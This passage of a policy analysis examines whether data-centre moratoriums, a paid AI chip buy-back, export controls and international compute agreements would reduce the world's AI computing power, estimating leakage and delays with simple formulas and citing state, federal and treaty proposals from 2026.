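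Neither queue shows how much developers will build. The Texas queue is more than five times the state's record peak demand, and developers can enter the same project in several places. WXXI News reports 30 pending applications in New York. Five of the proposals described by the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) total about 1.6 gigawatts. At least one of them, a 300-megawatt project in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was on hold in June because of a backlog at the grid operator. That delay began before the moratorium, so the moratorium did not cause it.

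### Texas and the other states

Texas, where a project refused in New York might well have gone, announced its own pause in August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid while officials audited the projects in the queue. In September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, so the regulator suspended them and switched to paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

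The permit pause lasted about two months. The regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after the grid operator said it had collected the information it needed on the projects' effects on local communities. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a planned $24 billion data centre. The operator's full findings were due on 10 December. Resuming environmental permits did not by itself lift the August pause on grid connections.

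The reprieve could be short. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. Developers have a strong reason to get permits before then. The incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have also promised pauses, though Ohio's would still let developers build if they paid all utility costs and met labour and environmental conditions.

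Most other proposals have not become law. The Rockefeller Institute of Government counted 14 states that had considered moratoriums by June 2026. The bills' thresholds ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, and some bills set none. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project at a former paper mill. Towns have also adopted bans. Lysander, near Syracuse, adopted a six-month ban in May while residents were opposing a 300-megawatt proposal.

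### Does every refused megawatt go elsewhere?

Depp argues that when a government prohibits a data centre, demand persists and the facility "simply goes elsewhere". Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment out of the state. Both are predictions by opponents of the moratorium. They may be right, but neither includes an example of a project that moved.

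Construction figures don't settle the question yet. UA.News' *Winners of US gubernatorial elections promise to limit data centers* cites figures from the property firm CBRE showing that developers were building 7,481 megawatts of data-centre capacity across North America's eight biggest markets in the first half of 2026, almost a quarter more than in the same period of 2025. These figures predate New York's order. Even a similar rise in 2027 would be weak evidence for or against relocation without an estimate of how much developers would have built anyway.

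A project can move without adding to total computing capacity. Suppose New York refuses a company, which then takes a grid connection in Ohio that another company would have used. Ohio gets no more capacity than it would have had anyway. The refused capacity is replaced only if the second company, or another company displaced in turn, builds on a site that would otherwise have gone unused.

The effect of a local ban on total computing depends on whether chips or powered sites are scarcer. If chips are scarce and powered sites are plentiful, refusing a site has almost no effect. Imagine that factories make enough chips in a year to fill 10 gigawatts of data centres, and developers have 12 gigawatts of sites ready. Blocking 1 gigawatt leaves 11, which is still enough for every chip. If developers have only 9 gigawatts ready, blocking 1 gigawatt leaves 8, and the chips waiting for a site increase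 from 1 gigawatt's worth to 2.

The backlogs in New York and Texas suggest that grid connections are scarce in some places, which makes complete replacement within a year or two unlikely. But companies can partly avoid the grid. Depp describes a developer in Pennsylvania that proposed a 450-megawatt site beside a gas plant and said it could draw power directly from the plant. Such alternatives cost more than a grid connection, but a company in a hurry may pay, so replacement is more likely within five years than within one.

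Moving a project still delays it. If a 300-megawatt data centre opens 18 months late in another state, the delay removes 450 megawatt-years of computing even though the final capacity is the same. The operator may recover some of that loss by filling the later site with faster chips than it would have installed in the earlier one.

Relocation also gets harder as more places impose limits. Kazakhstan, for example, took in miners from China and then restricted them. A developer who leaves New York can choose among dozens of states, but if Texas, Ohio and Georgia all adopt pauses, the remaining states will have longer queues and probably more local opposition. A national moratorium, which some American politicians have proposed, would rule out every state but still let developers build abroad.

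If a state of New York's size refuses new capacity, most of it seems likely to be built elsewhere eventually, because the state has a small share of the market and developers have many other places to try. The claim that every megawatt is replaced is too strong, especially in the first few years.

### From unpaid bans to paid retirement

The limits on data centres make it harder to open new sites but don't retire any chips, whereas a buy-out would remove machines that already work. A government could buy and scrap 100,000 chips without affecting the number of new sites, or it could freeze new sites while existing ones fill up, as in Dublin.

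China's ban shut down working machines but left them with owners who had lost their income at home and could recover some of it by selling the machines abroad. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* points out that mobile, idle equipment lets the hash rate recover even when factories can't quickly make more machines. If China had bought and destroyed the machines instead, the recovery would have depended on new production and would probably have taken longer than six months.

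It would only have been a delay, though. Mining machines last two to five years, so miners soon have to decide where to put the replacements, whatever happens to the old machines. AI companies also replace their chips regularly.

Payment would also give owners less reason to hide their chips. A miner under an unpaid ban gains by hiding, whereas an owner who has sold a chip and handed it over no longer has it to hide. But a voluntary buy-out gets only the chips that owners are willing to sell, while a ban applies to everyone by law.

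AI chips may be easier to redeploy than bitcoin machines, which can do only one kind of calculation. Ju and colleagues compared bitcoin with Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then mined mostly on graphics chips. These chips are more flexible than bitcoin machines, and many AI chips descend from them. Ethereum's hash rate fell by 26% after China's ban, about half as much as bitcoin's. Bitcoin mining also became concentrated among fewer large participants for over six months, while the distribution of Ethereum mining hardly changed. Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to Ethereum's flexible hardware, which owners can resell or put to other uses.

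A simpler explanation is that less of Ethereum's mining was in China. Ju and colleagues estimate that China had about 25% of Ethereum mining and 75% of bitcoin mining, although the bitcoin figure matches Cambridge's estimate for 2019 rather than for the months before the ban. They try to adjust for the difference, but with only two cryptocurrencies, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of exposure to China from the effect of hardware. More direct evidence comes from September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. Some owners switched their graphics chips to other cryptocurrencies, which reduced the electricity saving. A rule that bans one use of AI chips but leaves the chips in place could fail in the same way, because the owners can run something else on them.

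## Would a compute buy-back in one country reduce the world's computing power?

No government seems to have paid owners to retire AI chips, and no published proposal seems to describe such a scheme in full. Any answer therefore has to be based on reasoning about how the chip market works.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the closest thing to a buy-back design, in a single paragraph. It suggests that governments could buy chips and put them in monitored data centres, or let owners keep their chips if they house them there, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, to certify that they are destroyed and won't be repaired for use elsewhere. According to the paper, these payments would probably be most useful for small clusters, of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The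 paragraph sets no price, budget or target. The programme wouldn't reduce computing power, because the working chips would keep running.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests requiring companies to pay a deposit before they train a model and rewarding those that use fewer computing operations. It ties the deposits to energy use and safety problems. A deposit on every new chip, refunded when the owner hands the chip in for destruction, would be close to a buy-back. An informal forum post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, discusses a hypothetical 95% cut in chip production for a few years, without any payment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include caps on chip production, but the comparison does not list paying owners to retire chips as a type of policy.

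### From chipmaking machines to rented computing

An advanced AI chip begins with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculations. The logic needs high-bandwidth memory to feed it data quickly enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. A packaging plant then joins the logic and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates packaging too, and that no alternative has comparable scale.

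Nvidia, Google and other designers order chips from these factories. Server makers build the chips into racks, which go into data centres with enough power and cooling. The owner can use the chips or rent them out over a network. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count of 30 countries where public cloud companies offer AI-capable graphics chips.

Customers of a closed American data centre could rent computing abroad almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the main weakness of rules that work through cloud companies. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could also push computing offshore. But if every foreign chip is already in use, displaced customers can only get computing by outbidding someone else. The world's computing power recovers only if foreign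 owners install more chips or run their existing ones for longer.

The production stage with the least capacity limits chip output. Suppose fabrication plants can make logic for 12 million chips a year, memory makers can supply enough for 10 million, and packaging plants can assemble 11 million. The industry ships 10 million. If the price rises, output stays at 10 million until memory makers expand, and then packaging capacity limits it to 11 million. To estimate how quickly others could replace its cut, a government has to identify the stage that limits output now and the one that would limit it next.

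### Which stage is full?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) called the supply of AI chips highly inelastic. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter.

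Fast growth doesn't prove that supply is elastic. Broadcom may have reserved its factory capacity long before, or taken capacity that other designers wanted. If so, a sudden shortage of chips would not have raised total production that quarter.

Other evidence on scarcity is mixed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes chip buyers facing allocation queues, deposits and volatile prices. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes a White House official who said in July 2025 that he saw no shortage. But that remark is more than a year old, and the article uses it to oppose a bill meant to relieve a shortage. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, H100 rental prices fell from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025. Older chips were evidently easy to rent then, even if buyers had to queue for new ones.

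The clearest sign of a local shortage is in power, where grid connections in New York, Texas and Dublin have long waits. It is harder to tell whether fabrication, memory or packaging limits chip production most, or how long each would take to expand beyond its current plans. The calculations below assume, as in the earlier factory example, that extra capacity takes about three years to add. An entirely new way of making chips is unlikely to arrive sooner, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

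### Four American schemes

Applying the leakage formula derived earlier, s·e / (s·e + d), to each scheme requires identifying the market and the producers who are free to respond. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, so s is 0.25 if the scheme binds everyone in the country. If American owners may replace what they retire, s is 1. The table's figures for a limit on production are based on the assumption that American factories make a tenth of the world's AI chips.

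The elasticities are assumptions too. For chips, e is 0.05 while factories are full and 1 after they expand, and d is 0.5. For data-centre sites, e is 0.2 while grid connections are scarce and 3 when they are plentiful, and d is 0.1. The ranges in brackets cover cases where supply is half as responsive as assumed and demand twice as responsive, or the reverse.

| US scheme | s | Share replaced while supply is tight | Share replaced once supply can expand |
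|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new sites | 0.25 | 33% (11–67%) | 88% (65–97%) |
| Chip retirement, replacement allowed | 1 | 9% (2–29%) | 67% (33–89%) |
| Chip retirement, cap on new purchases | 0.25 | 2% (1–9%) | 33% (11–67%) |
| Limit on chip production | 0.9 | 8% (2–26%) | 64% (31–88%) |

These figures hold for small cuts, such as a ban that blocks 1% of the world's new sites. A ban on every new American site would raise prices much more, and the formula would be unreliable.

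A ban on new sites doesn't reduce chip production, so owners only need to find sites for their chips in other countries. Higher rents hardly reduce demand for sites, because an owner who has paid $31,000 for a chip won't leave it in a warehouse to save on rent. If other countries already have spare powered sites, the 88% leakage rate applies from the start. It falls to 33% only if sites are scarce abroad as well.

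If a buy-back destroys chips but lets owners replace them, the old chips can't be used elsewhere, so only new ones can take their place. While factories are at full capacity, an American owner who orders a replacement gets a chip that another buyer would have had, and the world total stays lower. This effect ends when factories expand. If owners respond in proportion to their current share, about 50 percentage points of the 67% replaced by then would be slippage inside the United States and 17 would be leakage abroad.

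**Chip retirement with a cap on purchases.** A cap prevents the slippage, but it can also send new chips abroad. Suppose the government scraps 100 chips and a strict cap makes American owners buy 300 fewer than they had planned. Factories running at full capacity still make those 300 chips and sell them to foreign buyers at a slightly lower price. American computing falls by 400 chips but the world's falls by only 100, so leakage is 75%. The 2% in the table therefore applies only to a cap that stops owners from replacing the scrapped chips but allows the purchases they had already planned. A tighter cap would cut American computing further, but it would cut the world total further only if it led factories to produce less.

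Because TSMC dominates chip production, a limit on American factories would cover little of the world's output. The government could instead limit how many chips American companies order from factories anywhere. If those companies design nine-tenths of the world's AI chips, s falls to 0.1 and long-run leakage to 17%. But their cancelled orders would free production lines in Taiwan. A foreign designer with a competitive chip ready could use those lines, and if that raised e to 2, leakage would be 29%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an observation that AI hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, so a designer starting from scratch would be slower to take advantage.

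A production limit can also have a longer effect than retiring chips. According to commentary on a treaty article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, selling a country chips affects its AI development for only a few years, while selling it chipmaking equipment can add to production for many years.

The American share matters most for the capped scheme. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity. With that share, long-run leakage from the capped scheme would be 48% instead of 33%. The paper also found that American companies operate 48% of data-centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment. A scheme that bound those companies abroad as well as at home would cover about 76% of world capacity, and leakage would fall to 32%. That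 calculation is rough, since the investment data end in 2024, include planned projects and are only a proxy for computing power.

### A tenth of America's chips for a month's delay

The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that even a large purchase would set it back only briefly. Suppose the stock multiplies by g each year and a government buys and destroys a fraction f of it.

1. The stock falls to 1 − f of its former size.
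2. To recover, it has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f).
3. In t years it grows by a factor of gᵗ, so it recovers when gᵗ = 1/(1 − f).
4. The delay in years is therefore **t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)**.

If the United States has three-quarters of the stock and retires a tenth of its chips, f is 7.5%. With g at 2.5, the delay is 0.085 years, or 31 days.

| Share of US chips retired | Share of world stock (f) | Delay if nobody replaces them | Delay if others replace two-thirds |
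|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 31 days | 10 days |
| 25% | 18.75% | 83 days | 26 days |
| 50% | 37.5% | 187 days | 53 days |

The three-quarters share and the original growth figure come from data on large AI clusters, not on all chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year, but its dataset covers only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch's newer figure for chip sales gives the same growth rate. It measures new chips instead of the whole stock, though the two would grow at the same rate if sales had grown steadily for long enough. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, which would make the delay 35 days. With an American share of 54% and g at 2.5, the delay would be 22 days.

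These delays also assume that the smaller stock keeps growing at the same percentage rate. That is unlikely while factories are running at full capacity, because they would make the same number of new chips with or without the purchase. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and a government scraps 7.5. A year later the world has 242.5 units instead of 250, which puts it only 12 days behind where it would have been. After two years it is 5 days behind, and many of the scrapped chips would have been near the end of their useful lives anyway.

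In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Buying 7.5% of the stock would have removed about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and, at the 2025 price of an H100, cost about $35 billion, or $1.1 billion for each day of initial delay. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone added more than that in the third quarter of 2026, at 2 million H100-equivalents.

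Slower growth has a much larger effect. If a limit on production reduced g from 2.5 to 2, the stock would be 8 times its starting size after three years instead of 15.6 times. It would take almost another year to reach 15.6 times, and the delay would grow for as long as the limit held.

### What chip counts miss

Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, they make up for the loss of 7.5% of the world's chips in 7 to 26 days. Most of that progress would have happened without a buy-back, so it isn't leakage. The cut still leaves developers with less effective computing than they would otherwise have had.

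A scheme could also speed up the development of more efficient methods, because a higher computing price gives developers more reason to economise. The credits proposed in *AI Cap-and-Trade* would add to that incentive. They might suit a government that wants to save electricity, but could defeat an effort to slow AI capabilities. However, researchers test new methods on chips, so a large enough cut in supply could slow the discovery of better methods.

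Owners can also use their remaining chips more of the time. If chips are busy 60% of the time before a scheme retires 7.5% of them, the rest can do the same amount of work by being busy 65% of the time. No factory needs to expand, so this could happen within days. It does require that the chips were idle because of a lack of customers, rather than faults or maintenance.

Resale affects both the price of a buy-back and what it achieves. An Nvidia spokesperson has argued that older chips keep their value because other users buy them for less demanding work. Princeton CITP's article gives reasons to doubt this. Buyers need power, cooling and expertise, so most potential buyers are companies that already have too many old chips. Newer chips also do far more work with the same electricity, so where power is scarce, an old chip uses power that a newer one could put to better use.

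If that is right, owners would sell old chips cheaply, but the government would be buying chips they were about to retire anyway. The purchase could even speed up the installation of new ones. If a data centre with a fixed power supply replaces its old chips with ones that do three times as much work per watt, its computing power triples. If Nvidia is right, old chips cost more to buy but retiring them removes more computing power, and owners left out of the scheme have a better market abroad for theirs.

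A buy-back could reduce the world's total computing power without reducing what is available for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading AI companies, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding it faster than the world as a whole. If a flat payment attracted mostly slow chips, the leading companies could keep theirs and outbid smaller customers for whatever became scarce. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a drop from 15 million H100-equivalents to 14 million would still leave plenty.

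If a scheme instead bought the largest clusters, it would delay particular training runs by more than the cut in the world's total computing power suggests, because assembling another cluster takes time even if the chips exist. But it would not affect models developers had already trained, since a finished model can run on only a few chips. Epoch expects the leading companies to take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. Cuts in the world total would then affect them more directly, because they would have fewer other customers to outbid.

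### How rivals might respond

The formula treats foreign producers as businesses that respond to prices. Governments may also build computing capacity for strategic reasons, and people disagree about how China would react to an American cut.

Those who expect China to catch up can cite the draft treaty's estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Barnett warns that a state which slows its own development risks falling behind. He adds that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and a government that expected other countries to copy an American buy-back could do the same. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as highly inventive despite having far less computing power. Their experience suggests that a shortage of chips doesn't stop them from competing, though we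 can't tell from it how much faster they would have moved with more.

Others think the United States has room to slow down. *America First*, a Substack essay, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could set the pace alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that worrying about AI safety would affect the race too little to matter, and that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This argument is about safety measures in general, so it may not apply to a government scrapping a large share of its chips. Another argument is that Chinese developers progress partly by copying American methods and models, so if American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy and the gap would close more slowly than it has in the past.

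According to Gomes, China has about 15% of the computing power in the data on large clusters, a fifth of the American share. If the United States stopped adding chips and China's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would match the American stock in about 21 months. If the United States also scrapped a tenth of its chips at the start, China would do so about six weeks sooner. The draft treaty's six months is shorter because it concerns the gap between companies' models, and a company can match a rival's model without its country matching the chip stock of the rival's country.

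China's share of frontier AI chips is uncertain. In the Epoch data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, companies with known holdings own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million, or 5.5%, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them unknown, and could include smuggled chips. A smaller Chinese stock would give the United States more time, but unknown holdings make it harder to notice if China speeds up.

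A rival can catch up without any leakage. If China builds as many chips as it would have built anyway, the American lead shrinks, but the world total still falls by the full amount of the cut. A country that is already building as fast as it can can't build more in response. An American government might still reject a buy-back to protect its lead, but that is a separate objection from leakage.

If China does build more in response, new Chinese chip factories would be a greater threat to the scheme than a rush of Chinese orders. Suppose the United States scraps 7.5% of the world's computing power and China responds by acquiring an extra 2%, whatever the price. If those chips come from factories that supply the whole world and are already running at full capacity, other buyers go without them and the cut remains 7.5%. If China makes them in factories of its own that it would not otherwise have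 built, they replace about 27% of the cut, and the factories can go on to make more.

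## What coverage and enforcement would a compute reduction need?

Wider coverage would make it harder for China or anyone else to replace the compute that the United States cuts, but it would also require enforcing limits on companies and countries that would rather ignore them.

### Three levels of coverage

A scheme that covers only American data centres leaves almost everyone else free to expand. Owners abroad can buy the chips that American owners don't, chip factories can keep growing, and American customers can rent computing from data centres in other countries.

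A wider scheme would bind the few countries that control advanced chipmaking: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, which supplies many of the machines and materials. If they limited production together, data-centre owners elsewhere could bid up the price of chips, but only Chinese chipmakers could make many more.

If the reduction also covered China, it would cover every country with an advanced chip industry, and a newcomer would need many years to build one. Owners could still run existing chips for more hours.

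The table applies the leakage formula with the same long-run chip elasticities as before (1 for supply and 0.5 for demand). The uncovered shares in the last two rows are assumptions.

| What the scheme limits | Main producers free to expand | Uncovered share | Long-run leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in American data centres, with a cap on purchases | Data-centre owners abroad | 25% | 33% |
| Chip production outside China | Chinese chipmakers | 5–20% | 9–29% |
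| Chip production everywhere, including China | Newcomers | 1% | 2% |

The middle row is the least certain. If Chinese subsidies tripled the supply elasticity there, leakage would be 23% to 55%.

Limiting production also changes who bears the cost. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose sales, and a buy-back that paid only data-centre owners would not compensate them. They would presumably want a share of the money.

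The United States can already influence some foreign factories without an agreement. A rule it issued in November 2026 requires a licence for certain advanced chips if their designer lacks American approval, wherever the chips are going. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that don't yet have approval. A similar rule could stop some foreign designers from taking over production lines in Taiwan that American companies had given up. But a compute reduction would have to control how many chips the factories make, rather than who gets them, as the November rule does.

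### Enforcing export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are the best available evidence on whether governments can keep track of chips. They provide little evidence about cutting the total supply, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China usually goes to a buyer somewhere else.

As the controls tightened, chip demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to rent computing to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. Companies would have built some of those data centres anyway because of the AI boom.

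Other chips entered China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that outsiders can see little of this smuggling. If owners in the earlier buy-back example resold 140,000 H100s instead of destroying them, they would undo about an eighth of the 1.1 million-chip cut. Diversion has also included new hardware. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions Nvidia B300s, a recent model, in a data centre used by China Telecom.

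Enforcement depends on officials' willingness to act as well as on what they can detect. The Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it. The department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its trade blacklist only in late November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal. Chip companies have had good reason to resist controls because Chinese orders made up more than 20% of Nvidia's sales in 2022, according to Lawfare.

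Even strictly enforced export controls would not stop China from making its own chips. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still thought Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both officials had an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

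Rhodium Group modelled how much computing power Chinese companies would have in 2030. Its loose scenario lets them rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. Its strict scenario closes off smuggling and rental and withdraws licences for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can legally buy. The table converts Rhodium's ratios into units of Chinese computing power per 100 US units.

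| Controls | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 33 |
| Strict | 6 | 20 |

If the American total is the same in every case, enforcement and Chinese chipmaking matter about equally. In 2027, Chinese companies have about 14 units of computing in the loose scenario and about 8 in the strict one, so stricter enforcement would reduce their computing by roughly 40% before new Chinese factories could make much difference.

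### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For several years a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them legally in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand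 and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file monthly reports.

The threshold is high compared with those in proposed treaties. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft superintelligence treaty's limit, in about 39 days. That makes the threshold too high for a control meant to prevent such runs, though not for one meant to preserve a national lead.

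Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to judge the results. Bessent's claim on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed" was premature.

The rule may also be legally vulnerable. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Yet BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. A compute reduction that relied on similar powers would be legally safer if a new law authorized it.

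A compute reduction would need a rental rule for American customers instead. The November rule is a usable legal model because it applies according to the customer's ultimate parent, and suppliers are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres, reportedly for sites above 20 megawatts. It would last until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment, and then expressly ended the moratorium.

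The bill covers "construction or upgrading", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If that includes fitting newer chips in existing buildings, the bill would block a form of slippage that New York's moratorium allows. But the phrase refers to "new AI data center projects", so courts might read it more narrowly. A site just under the 20-megawatt threshold could also hold almost 30,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figures for the power that the world's AI chips draw.

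The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws, according to Ocasio-Cortez's office. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report, says the ban would cover AI chips and affect countries including China.

The export ban is the part of the bill that addresses leakage. Suppose factories make enough chips each year for 10 gigawatts of data centres, and the moratorium blocks 6 gigawatts of new American sites. Without an export ban, owners would look for sites abroad for all 6 gigawatts' worth of chips. The ban limits them to countries whose laws qualify. If those countries have room for an extra 2 gigawatts, leakage is at most 33%, and chip buyers have a reason to cancel orders for the other 4 gigawatts' worth.

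However, the reported test concerns a country's safety, labour and environmental laws, not how much it builds, so a country could pass and still expand as fast as its power supply allowed. The ban also wouldn't cover Chinese chips, American chips already abroad, or computing that Americans rent from foreign data centres. Its effect on new chips depends on how the bill defines an export, because factories in Taiwan can ship directly to other countries. Existing American export rules cover many foreign-made chips, and the ban would need to do the same.

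The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors and was unlikely to pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may improve the bill's chances, but it lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. President Trump could also veto it.

### Two proposals for worldwide limits

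*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the only initial members of its executive council, but others could join later. The proposal estimates that if both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years, compared with about six months if the United States paused alone.

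The coalition would first have to find the chips. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity-use data, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips. They would track new chips from the factory, since a few companies make most of them. Inspectors would then check whether chips in monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones.

The draft's limits on chips and training are consistent with each other. An owner could keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, the level above which training needs approval, and about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. The ban is strict by current standards, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the banned level.

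The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It could use export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". This system also tracks chips and restricts exports, but it relies more on controls inside the hardware. For example, chips could have a built-in limit on training operations or need a licence to keep working. The paper acknowledges that some of these mechanisms aren't ready. Under its proposal, experts would lower the limits as better methods allowed developers to train capable models with less computing.

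The Pause Button is closer to a compute reduction because it includes production quotas. Unlike a training limit or a registry, a quota reduces the number of new chips, as long as chip-producing countries enforce it.

### Bringing China into an agreement

China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that Chinese models are catching up and that China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. A slowdown now would limit China just as those advantages began to matter. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

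In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't sign a deal that makes it permanently second, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress unless both sides slow down. Restricting trade in chips is an obvious way to slow China's progress.

Suppose, using Rhodium's figures, that the United States has 100 units of computing in 2027 and China has 14 under loose controls. If each retired 10%, China would still have about a seventh as much as the United States, so it would gain nothing in relative terms. A limit of 50 units each would let China catch up, but few American politicians would accept it. The threat of tighter controls makes refusal worse for China, since strict controls would leave it with 8 units instead of 14. By 2030, though, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking would give it 20 units even under strict controls,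 so American bargaining power could shrink within a few years.

The United States must also be able to withdraw the threat. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to continue whatever they agree to, they have no reason to make concessions. Many American supporters of the controls want them for military reasons as well, so Chinese leaders may find a promise to lift them hard to believe.

### Terms for a paid scheme

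A government that paid owners to retire chips would need terms that no existing proposal seems to set out in full. The terms should begin by requiring owners to prove that they owned and operated the chips, using serial numbers, purchase records, and electricity and usage logs for the year before the government announced the scheme. The logs would show which chips had been idle, and payments could depend on how much each chip had been used. Lenders with a claim on the chips would have to consent.

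Inspectors would then match the serial numbers and watch the owner destroy the chips. The owner should also destroy the attached memory, since the supply of memory may limit how many new chips can be made. The payer could withhold part of the payment until later audits.

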